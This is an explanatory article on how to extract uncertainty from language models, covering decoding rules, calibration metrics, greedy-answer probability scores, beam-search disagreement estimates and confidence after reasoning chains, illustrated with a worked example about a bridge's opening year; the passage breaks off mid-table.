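# Getting a language model's uncertainty out of it: greedy decoding, beam search, repeated sampling and stated confidence

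## The output distribution and what one random answer leaves out

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called a prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. These probabilities make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. When someone asks a factual question, the distribution covers every answer the model could write, but the user sees only one. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover more of the information in this distribution, so that a person or another program can judge whether to accept an answer, look the matter up or leave the question alone. Its methods all start from the output distribution. Some read off the probability of one answer, while others generate many answers and compare them, or ask the model how sure it is.

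### How probabilities become text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, put the vocabularies of modern models at well over a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole answer, its sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

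p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of any one answer is easy to compute, but there are far too many possible answers to compute it for all of them. Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. Every practical method therefore works from a small part of the distribution.

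Aboulalaâ also objects to the common description of a language model as a machine that predicts the next best word. The network outputs a probability for every possible token, and choosing one of them is a separate decision. A decoding rule is any rule for making that decision, and so for turning the output distribution into text.

Sampling draws each next token at random according to its probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so sampling one token at a time produces whole answers with exactly the frequencies the model assigns them. Plain sampling is therefore the right tool for studying the distribution, but it is less suited to writing long texts. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and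 everything after it builds on the mistake. Chat products therefore usually trim the distribution first, most often with top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 0.95.

Temperature is a setting that changes the next-token probabilities before a token is drawn. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

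Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it involves no chance, but it can still miss the most probable text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 but leads to three equally likely endings, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding takes the 0.6 branch and ends with a text of probability 0.2, although the other branch leads to a text of probability 0.4. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts instead of one. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the few most probable results. It ends with several distinct answers and the probability of each.

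Some users cannot choose among these rules. Aboulalaâ reports that beam search has disappeared from conversational systems and that the norm in 2026 is sampling with a temperature and a top-p threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the default temperature of their APIs to 1, and several of the most advanced models now accept only their default sampling settings.

### The year a bridge opened

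An invented example shows what is at stake. Someone asks a model what year a certain bridge opened, and the output distribution contains just five texts:

| Text | Sequence probability | Year it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 0.35 | 1913 |
| 1912 | 0.30 | 1912 |
| In 1912 | 0.15 | 1912 |
| 1915 | 0.10 | 1915 |
| 1920 | 0.10 | 1920 |

Each year is one token. "In 1912" takes two, with probability 0.15 for "In" and then 1 for "1912" after it.

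Greedy decoding returns "1913" because it is the most probable text, even though the most probable meaning is 1912, whose two wordings have a combined probability of 0.45. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. It dealt with multiple-choice tests, where a right answer such as "computer" can lose because some of its probability has gone to "PC", which was not among the options. The remedy, stated formally in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each concept and choose the concept with the largest total.

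One random draw shows neither fact. It gives "1913" 35% of the time, 1912 in one wording or the other 45% of the time, and one of the two remaining years 20% of the time. If "1920" comes out, it looks exactly as it would if the model had given 1920 a probability of 0.99. A draw of "1912" doesn't show that 1912 leads or by how much. A second draw would add some information, because two independent draws name the same year with probability 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.10², or about 0.35. The second answer would therefore contradict the first about two times in three.

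Lowering the temperature can change which meaning is most probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "1913" rises to 0.48, while "1912" and "In 1912" get 0.35 and 0.09. The total for 1912 is now only 0.44, so 1913 has become the most probable meaning as well as the most probable text. A low temperature favors the most probable single text, which puts an answer split across several wordings at a disadvantage. Samples drawn at a low temperature therefore give a biased estimate of the output distribution.

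### Three questions about the same table

Someone who could see the whole table might want to know what the model would answer if asked again, or how likely a particular answer, say 1912, is to be correct. They might also want to know whether the spread comes from gaps in what the model learned or from a question that has several right answers. Discussions of uncertainty often don't separate these three questions.

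Many authors use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. Lin and Trivedi (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, separated them early on, defining uncertainty as the dispersion of the possible answers to a given input and confidence as a property of one particular answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, keep the distinction and explain that confidence helps decide whether to accept an answer, while uncertainty helps decide whether to abstain or use a tool such as a search engine. In the bridge example, a user who draws 1912 and a user who draws 1920 face the same uncertainty, but they have no reason to trust their answers equally. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, apply the same distinction to methods that compare samples, some of which score one answer against its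 alternatives while others score the distribution as a whole.

The table fully describes how the model would answer if asked again, but it does not necessarily show whether 1912 is correct. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, rewards a model for predicting the next token of existing text, so its probabilities estimate how often a token follows, and a false statement can be a very likely continuation. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability means typical, "not correct". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Kalai and Vempala as showing that even a model whose probabilities match its training text must produce some false statements about facts that appear there only once, and that the share of such facts sets a lower bound on how often it does so.

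In many cases, though, the distribution over meanings does indicate how likely an answer is to be right. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was right. They ran more than 650 of these evaluations, with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly. When the largest group held 70% of the answers, it was right about 70% of the time. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters.

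They argue that if a model's leading answer held 70% of the probability on a set of questions but was right on only 60% of them, the model could improve its score on the training objective simply by lowering the leading answer's probability whenever it is 70%. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the network can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. Only part of this argument has a full proof, but it predicts where calibration should fail, and the experiments mostly support those predictions. Post-training, which makes a model follow instructions or reason, often optimises a reward instead of the fit to text, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Calibration also suffered on mathematics when the models wrote out their reasoning first, because the network cannot then predict its answer before it starts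 writing. In this setting, base models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

So answers with a probability of 0.45, like 1912 here, might be right 45% of the time in a base model that answers directly, less often in a post-trained model, and far more often after written reasoning. You can't tell which case applies from the number alone. Calibration, where it holds, describes accuracy across many questions, so it doesn't guarantee anything about one bridge.

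Repeated sampling fails most clearly to reveal an error when every sample repeats it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong greedy answers and drew 15 further samples for each. When all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, they called it a self-consistent error. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes samples agree more often, so some of these errors would probably show a little spread at temperature 1. They also found that Llama3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing answers with a second model could therefore expose most of these mistakes,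 which resampling the first model would rarely do.

Answers can also be spread out because the question has several right answers. If the request were "name a year in which a bridge opened in this city", 1912, 1913, 1915 and 1920 might all be right, and the same table would describe a model that knows the city well. With N equally good answers, each gets a probability of 1/N, so a method that treats low probability as doubt reports more doubt the more right answers there are. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) documents this effect and also the opposite effect, which occurs when a question is too vague to answer. Models seldom ask what such a question means. They settle on one reading and answer consistently, so the measured uncertainty is lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

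Statisticians call spread aleatoric when it belongs to the task and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. The usual way to separate them is to imagine many models that all fit the training data. The average spread within each model counts as aleatoric, and the disagreement between models counts as epistemic. A deployed language model is only one model, as Lin and colleagues point out, so the disagreement is zero and all the spread counts as aleatoric, including any that comes from missing knowledge. Separating the two requires more information than one model's output distribution for one prompt, and some methods get it by varying the prompt.

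### Four ways to score a confidence

Uncertainty in the sense of dispersion has no true value to check an estimate against. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that correctness does have one, so most studies judge a method by how well its scores predict which answers are right. A score can do this well in two senses. Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the answers are right, and discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale.

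To see how the common measures work, suppose a method gives four answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the answers at 0.9 and 0.6 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. With one bin above 0.5 and one below, the gap is 0.10 for the bin with three answers and 0.30 for the bin with one, so the ECE is 0.15. Perfect calibration gives 0. The result depends on the choice of bins. Putting each of these answers in its own bin would raise the ECE to 0.40, and Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best.

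The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 4, or 0.225. Lower is better, and a method can lower its score both by being better calibrated and by separating easy questions from hard ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has four such pairs, and only the pair of 0.6 (right) and 0.8 (wrong) is in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

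The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) asks what happens when a system withholds its least confident answers first. It plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as more and more drop out, and compares the area under that curve with two others, one for rejecting at random and one for an oracle that rejects wrong answers first:

PRR = (area for the method − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

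In the example, accuracy is 0.50 when the method rejects no answers, 0.67 when it rejects one and 0.50 when it rejects two. The oracle reaches 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00 at the same points, and random rejection stays at 0.50 on average. The PRR is 0.4, where 1 matches the oracle and 0 is no better than random rejection. Researchers often stop the curve at half the answers, as here. *ReDAct* (2026) gives as the reason that heavy rejection inflates the apparent quality of the remaining answers. The PRR also works where quality comes in degrees, as in translation. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) points out this advantage over AUROC.

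A method that gives all four answers a confidence of 0.5 shows why one measure is not enough:

| Measure | Best value | The four confidences above | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| PRR | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The constant is perfectly calibrated, because half the answers are right, and useless for choosing among them. Halving all four original confidences would leave AUROC and PRR unchanged, but the confidences would no longer match how often the answers are right.

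All four measures also depend strongly on the questions in the test. *Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 methods on five models using 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. It computed PRR up to 75% rejection, so its values are not directly comparable with those computed up to 50%. On average, every method did worse when a question had several right answers instead of one, although a few methods improved slightly on two of the models. The PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.580 to 0.417. The PRR of stated confidence, a figure the model writes out itself, fell from 0.611 to 0.262, moving it from second place among the 16 methods to last.

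## Scoring the greedy answer by its probability

The cheapest uncertainty score reuses probabilities that the model computes anyway while it writes its answer. The program decodes greedily, takes the natural logarithm of each chosen token's probability, adds the logarithms up and changes the sign:

G-NLL = −[ln p(token 1 | prompt) + ln p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …]

The name is short for greedy negative log-likelihood and comes from Aichberger and colleagues. If the model gives every token a probability of 1, the score is 0, and it rises as the text becomes less probable. In the bridge example, greedy decoding returns "1913", so the score is −ln 0.35, or 1.05. The calculation has no settings to tune and gives the same result every time. It needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

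Earlier researchers had used the probability of the most likely text as a simple baseline. Aichberger and colleagues gave it the kind of derivation that entropy already had, then tested it against entropy.

### From a scoring rule to a single text

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. Every proper rule also gives a measure of a distribution's uncertainty, which is the expected penalty for forecasting that distribution when the outcomes are drawn from it. If this penalty is large, the outcome is hard to predict even with the right forecast.

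For a language model, the derivation starts from the whole set of models that would fit the training data. The expected penalty over that set has two parts:

total uncertainty = expected penalty under the model itself + extra penalty from not knowing which model is right

Like most researchers, Aichberger and colleagues leave out the second part, the epistemic uncertainty. G-NLL therefore measures only how spread out one model's own answers are, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes with high probability.

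The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −ln p(text), where p is the forecast probability of the text that came up. Its expected value is the Shannon entropy, which is 1.47 for the five texts in the bridge example. A real model can write too many texts to sum over, so researchers estimate the entropy by drawing samples and averaging their −ln p. Applying the same rule to groups of answers with the same meaning gives semantic entropy.

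Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the most probable text comes up and 1 if any other text does. The expected penalty is 1 minus the probability of the most probable text, or 0.65 for the bridge. Aichberger and colleagues instead use −ln of that probability, which ranks questions in the same order and is easier to compute when probabilities are very small. For the bridge, this again gives 1.05.

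Information theorists call this quantity the min-entropy. It is never larger than the Shannon entropy, and it depends only on the probability of the most likely text. If the remaining 0.65 of probability were spread over 2,000 possible years instead of 3, the min-entropy would still be 1.05, while the Shannon entropy would be much higher.

Finding the most probable text exactly is also infeasible, so G-NLL scores the text produced by taking the most probable token at each step. That text can't be more probable than the best one, so its score is always equal to or higher than the best text's score. In the earlier example of two branches, the greedy text scores 1.61 and the best text scores 0.92.

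Aichberger and colleagues add an argument about sample size. Someone estimating the min-entropy from random samples needs just one draw that comes close to the top text. If the texts within a tolerance ε of the top log-probability have a total probability of P, the estimate is within ε with probability 1 − δ after this many samples:

N ≥ (1/P) × ln(1/δ)

An entropy estimate has to average over the whole distribution, including its rare texts. If log-probabilities range from a to b, the corresponding guarantee is

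N ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For the bridge, with a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the formulas give 9 and 290 samples. The second number is a worst case, and about 100 samples would usually be enough here. Real answers, though, have a much wider range of log-probabilities, which makes the entropy harder to estimate. Aichberger and colleagues also ran simulations on artificial distributions small enough to calculate exactly. Greedy decoding reliably found the most probable text in all but one setting, while entropy estimates varied a good deal between sets of samples. The simulated texts were only two to four tokens long, so the results are only weak evidence about whole sentences.

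### One greedy answer against ten samples

The main experiment used six models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems) and NQ-Open (questions people had typed into Google). The models answered either in a short phrase or in a full sentence. The researchers graded the short phrases twice, once by word overlap with the reference answer and once with Llama-3.1-70B, and graded the sentences only with Llama-3.1-70B. This gave 18 settings, with results averaged over the three question sets in each.

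They compared G-NLL with five measures based on entropy, each computed from ten samples at a temperature tuned on separate questions. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best of the five, a form of semantic entropy that only counts how many samples fall into each group. G-NLL came first in 13 of the 18 settings, but its lead was statistically significant in only five of them.

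The practical difference was small. When the researchers dropped the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty, 72.9% of the rest were right with G-NLL, against 72.0% with the best sampling measure. The stronger argument for G-NLL is that it matched or beat these measures without generating any extra text.

Three of the five losses for the greedy answer's probability came on the instruction-tuned 70B model, the closest of the six to the models people use today. On short phrases the gap was narrow, with an AUROC of 0.792 against 0.799 by word overlap and 0.699 against 0.709 by the model's judgment. On full sentences it was wider, at 0.562 against 0.600, and 0.562 is not much better than guessing. The other two losses were also on sentences, with 0.612 against 0.624 for the pretrained Falcon Mamba and 0.615 against 0.629 for the instruction-tuned one.

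### Averages, entropies and extra texts

Multiplying probabilities makes long answers look doubtful. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a combined probability of 0.37, so an answer without a single doubtful word gets nearly the same score as "1913" in the bridge example. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sum of log-probabilities by the number of tokens, T:

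normalised probability = exp[(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t)]

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is 1 divided by this number.

Normalisation creates a different problem: averaging over predictable tokens can hide doubt about the one that matters. Suppose the model answers in a sentence of ten tokens, nine of them nearly certain and the year at probability 0.35. G-NLL is still 1.05, but the normalised probability is 0.90, and adding more predictable words would raise it further.

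In the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, normalising G-NLL lowered its AUROC in all 18 settings. Averaged over the six models, the loss was slight for phrases and large for sentences:

| Answers and how they were judged | G-NLL | Length-normalised | Best sampling measure overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases, judged by a model | 0.720 | 0.713 | 0.709 |
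| Full sentences, judged by a model | 0.617 | 0.547 | 0.606 |

*Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) found a similar gap with five other models and three question sets. The negative log-likelihood of the top text had an average AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.646 for its length-normalised version. Normalising helped with only one model, Gemma-7B, but it did so on all three question sets.

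Mean token entropy uses more of what the network computes. At each position it takes the entropy of the full next-token distribution, and then it averages over the answer:

mean token entropy = (1/T) × Σ over positions [−Σ over tokens p ln p]

Mean token entropy reflects alternatives that the model nearly chose, but averaging dilutes the uncertainty in the same way. In the bridge example, the answer "1913" has only one position, with an entropy of 1.47. The answer "In 1912" has a second position with no uncertainty, so the mean drops to 0.74, although the model is equally unsure about the year.

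Nguyen and colleagues extend the score in another direction by including a few more of the most probable texts. Their score, called PRO, uses the K most probable texts, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_K:

PRO = −ln p_K − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p_K)

Every text outside the top K has a probability of at most p_K, so replacing all those unknown probabilities with p_K gives a lower bound on the Shannon entropy. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the negative log-likelihood of the top text. For the bridge, it gives 1.05, 1.15, 1.39 and 1.47 for K from 1 to 4, and the last value equals the full entropy.

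PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739 and beat seven other measures in 11 of 15 settings. About two thirds of its average gain over the top text alone came from one model, Llama2-13B, on two of the question sets. With Falcon-40B, PRO and the top text alone scored nearly the same. PRO keeps only texts above a probability threshold, which the researchers tuned for each model and question set on about 100 questions with known answers. Without that threshold, using more texts didn't always help. On TriviaQA, going from one text to two raised the AUROC of Llama2-13B from 0.684 to 0.795 but lowered that of Gemma-2B from 0.806 to 0.803.

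The published examples also depart from the proof. In one, "John Quincy Adams", which has a probability of 0.455, appears three times among the ten texts, and the calculation counts it each time. The probabilities then sum to more than 1, and the score is 0.40. Counting each text once gives a score of 1.36. Some of PRO's advantage may therefore come from rewarding repeated answers, which is closer to measuring agreement than to estimating entropy.

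### What happens when the decoding rule changes

Greedy decoding is one of several rules that give the same text every time. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared it with several others on trivia questions, news summaries, German-to-English translation and programming problems. They scored each output by its sequence probability and by mean token entropy, and measured how well these scores predicted its quality.

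The most successful alternative was contrastive search. It considers the few most probable next tokens and picks the one with the best balance between high probability and low similarity to the text so far:

choice = the token with the highest value of (1 − α) × probability − α × greatest similarity to an earlier token

Similarity here compares the network's internal representations of the tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the mean PRR across the tasks, multiplied by 100 as in the study:

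| Model | Score | Greedy | Contrastive search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | Sequence probability | 23.60 | 24.01 | 13.96 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | Mean token entropy | 22.36 | 23.44 | 4.15 |
| Zephyr-7B | Sequence probability | 30.45 | 31.43 | 26.53 |
| Zephyr-7B | Mean token entropy | 26.82 | 28.14 | 22.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sequence probability | 26.90 | 27.27 | 25.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean token entropy | 28.22 | 28.99 | 27.06 |

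Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that contrastive search does better because it avoids repetition, which tends to make models overconfident. Its outputs were indeed less repetitive. But for most of the models, these results give little reason to switch from greedy decoding. The three models in the table gained only 0.4 to 1.3 points, and the researchers chose α separately for each task and quality measure, while greedy decoding has nothing to tune. Llama2-13B gained much more, with the mean PRR of sequence probability rising from 30.22 to 41.05, but more than half of that increase came from only 164 programming problems.

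Some of the other decoding rules made sequence probability a much worse measure of uncertainty. Contrastive decoding, which is a different method despite its similar name, subtracts a small, weak model's scores from the main model's. With Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the mean PRR of sequence probability to −12.22, which is worse than rejecting answers at random. Rules like this change the probabilities, so the score no longer describes the model's own output distribution. The training stage also mattered, as beam search did best in more cases with a Llama3-8B fine-tuned only on example answers than with the version further trained on human preferences.

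The task mattered far more than the choice between greedy decoding and contrastive search. With Zephyr-7B and greedy decoding, sequence probability had a PRR of 64.85 on trivia and 81.67 on translation, where Comet measured quality. The PRR was −5.63 for the factual consistency of summaries and −27.41 for working code. The code result comes from the same 164 problems, but it was also negative for Llama3-8B-RLHF and Qwen2.5-7B. A score that works well on short factual answers may be useless or misleading for programs.

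### Many wordings for one answer

G-NLL measures the probability of a text, so it can be high even when the model is uncertain only about phrasing. If a model put all its probability on the bridge having opened in 1912, but split it equally among ten ways of writing that, the score would be ln 10, or 2.30. That is more than twice the score in the original example, where the model is uncertain about the year. Longer answers can be phrased in more ways, which probably helps explain why G-NLL does much worse on sentences than on phrases.

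The zero-one rule also works on meanings. Aichberger and colleagues define the maximum cluster probability as the total probability of the most likely group of texts with the same meaning. For the bridge, that group is 1912, with a probability of 0.45 and a score of 0.80. Estimating this probability takes several answers and a way to group them, so it needs more computation than G-NLL. Aichberger and colleagues did not test it.

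A user can check for this problem by drawing a few samples for the questions with the highest scores. If the samples differ only in wording, the score is measuring phrasing.

### After a long chain of reasoning

The tests of G-NLL asked for a phrase or a sentence. Many current models first write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and only then give their answer. The probability of the final answer then means something different, because it depends on the reasoning that the model has just written. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates uncertainty about the question from uncertainty given one particular chain. The two are related by a sum over all the chains the model could have written:

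p(answer | prompt) = Σ over chains p(chain | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, chain)

Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude that the bridge opened in 1912 and 40% that it opened in 1913, and that the model assigns the answer token a probability of 0.999 at the end of every chain. The model's overall probability for 1912 is only about 0.6, but you can't tell that from the answer token's probability in a single chain.

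Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this effect by sampling 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. The reasoning chains averaged about 600 tokens. In samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, he compared the log-probability of the chosen option letter with that of the best alternative. Even there, the median gap was at least 20.4 nats, so the chosen letter was more than 700 million times as probable as the best alternative. He infers that the answer was already determined before the model reached the answer token.

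Across all questions, the gap exceeded 10 nats for 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, so it still carried some information about correctness. But there was no detectable difference between right and wrong answers to the same question. The answer token could therefore help a little in deciding which questions the model's answers should be distrusted on, but not in choosing between two conflicting answers to one question. These measurements come from one small model with no special training in reasoning.

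Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made the answers more accurate, but it made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one example, the model's confidence in a wrong measurement of 3 inches rose as its reasoning converged on that figure, and ended higher than when it answered without reasoning. Masking parts of the reasoning supported their explanation that the chain already implies the answer. Longer chains went with lower confidence on average, so length didn't explain the effect. The effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason than in the ordinary version prompted to reason. Agreement among ten samples stayed reliable, because different samples can follow different chains.

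The effect isn't universal. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities of answer letters in models from five providers. In many instruction-tuned models, and in the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral, nearly all the probability fell on one letter. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 it stayed spread out, and calibration was about as good as in the base models or better. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compare several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one early. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause but had no access to the training details. Their results for Qwen3 don't necessarily contradict those of Welch and colleagues, who tested image models and measured discrimination instead of calibration.

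The ECE can be low despite a collapse of this kind, just as it was 0 for the constant confidence of 0.5 in the earlier example. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the distribution of scores. If right and wrong answers both mostly score near 1, the answer token's probability does little to distinguish them.

One way around the problem is to read the probabilities before the model finishes reasoning. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) did this on two of its question sets. It stopped Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 235B 95% of the way through their reasoning and asked for an immediate single-token answer, because the probabilities at the real end were often too close to 1 to be useful. But stopping earlier doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence based on token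 probabilities stayed above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and its calibration was already poor at the first step and got worse as the reasoning went on.

Another option is to score the reasoning chain itself. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) defines a token's confidence as the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens at that position, which is high when one token dominates. Averaged over a chain, this separated right from wrong reasoning fairly well. Mean token entropy did badly in Bahuguna's data. It was 0.2232 nats over the whole chain and 0.2237 without the answer token, so the answer barely affected the score, which mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

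Scores for reasoning chains can also partly reflect length. One refinement averages token confidence over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined 8,000 chains from a small reasoning model on two sets of mathematics problems and found that this minimum keeps falling as a chain gets longer. A low value may therefore mean only that the chain is long, so anyone using such a score should check whether it predicts errors better than the token count does.

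## Listing distinct answers with beam search

Random sampling is a wasteful way to explore short answers because many draws repeat earlier ones. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and counted the repeats. About 30 to 50% of answers with two to four tokens were repeats, compared with about 17% of those with eight tokens or more. In the bridge example, about six of every ten draws would repeat an earlier answer.

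Someone who sees only the text needs to count repeats to estimate how probable each answer is. A program that can read the token probabilities gets a text's exact probability the first time, so a second copy adds nothing. Beam search never returns the same sequence of tokens twice. Its list also shows whether the alternatives agree with the greedy answer, which can't be learned from the greedy answer's probability alone.

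### Weighted disagreement

The method of Fadeeva and colleagues scores one chosen answer, normally the greedy one, by how much the model's other answers differ from it in meaning:

disagreement = Σ over texts p(text | prompt) × (1 − similarity of the text to the chosen answer)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, it came from DeBERTa, a smaller network that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The usual estimate draws M random samples and averages 1 − similarity over them.

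The beam version runs beam search with M beams and divides each text's probability by the total for all M, which gives weights that sum to 1. It then adds up each weight times 1 − similarity. With three beams, the bridge example gives this list, where 1 means a different year from 1913:

| Beam | Probability | Weight | 1 − similarity to "1913" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 0.35 | 0.4375 | 0 |
| 1912 | 0.30 | 0.3750 | 1 |
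| In 1912 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 1 |

The estimated disagreement is 0.5625. The true value is 0.65, because every text except "1913" names another year. The squared error is therefore 0.0077. Three random samples have an expected squared error of 0.65 × 0.35 / 3, or 0.076, about ten times as large. Matching the three beams would take about 30 samples.

The estimate is too low because the beams left out 1915 and 1920, which both disagree with 1913. Underestimates are probably common, since the list usually contains the chosen answer and the texts it omits often disagree with that answer. The weights keep improbable texts from counting too much. With all five texts on the list, an unweighted average would give a disagreement of 0.80, while the weighted one gives exactly 0.65.

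The same list corrects the greedy choice. The two wordings of 1912 have a combined weight of 0.5625, which makes 1912 the leading year, with an estimated disagreement of only 0.4375.

### How much probability the beams must hold

Fadeeva and colleagues prove a theorem about when beams estimate disagreement more accurately than the same number of samples. Let m be the total probability of the texts on the list, and let the gap be the difference between the average disagreement on the list and off it. Beam search involves no chance, so its only error comes from the missing texts and equals (1 − m) × gap. Sampling is right on average, but its estimate varies from one set of draws to the next, with an expected squared error of σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of 1 − similarity over random draws. Beams are therefore more accurate when

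(1 − m) × gap < σ / √M

For the bridge, the left side is 0.2 × 0.4375, or 0.09, and the right side is 0.28.

In practice nobody can compute the gap, because it depends on texts that the search never found. The theorem therefore adds a sufficient condition that needs only m:

m > 1 − 1/(2√M)

This requires the beams to hold 0.711 of the probability when there are three and 0.842 when there are ten. In the proof, these figures come from setting the gap and σ to their largest possible values, 1 and 1/2.

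The second substitution is in the wrong direction, because a guarantee must also cover small values of σ, where samples are most accurate. Suppose ten beams hold 0.85 of the probability and all agree with the chosen answer, while every answer outside the beams disagrees with it. The true disagreement is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, which gives a squared error of 0.0225. Ten samples would have a smaller expected squared error, 0.15 × 0.85 / 10, or about 0.0128, even though the beams pass the test.

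A slightly stricter condition does hold. The variance σ² can't be smaller than m(1 − m) × gap², and putting that into the first inequality gives

m > M / (M + 1)

The thresholds become 0.75 for three beams, which the bridge example still meets with 0.80, and 0.909 for ten.

Few real questions pass either version of the test. With ten beams on Gemma 3 4B, only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions reached even 0.842. The share was 40.9% for the shortest answers and 2.2% for the longest. Beams don't necessarily do worse on questions that fail the test, because the first inequality can hold at much lower values of m if the gap is small. The theorem also doesn't establish whether disagreement predicts mistakes, which can only be tested on questions with known answers.

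### Six models on six sets of questions

Fadeeva and colleagues compared ten beams with ten samples on six sets of questions. Two sets asked for facts from memory, two supplied a passage to read, and two were multiple choice. The table gives the average PRR over the six sets:

| Model | Sequence probability | Disagreement, samples | Disagreement, beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
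| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.344 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.471 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.376 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
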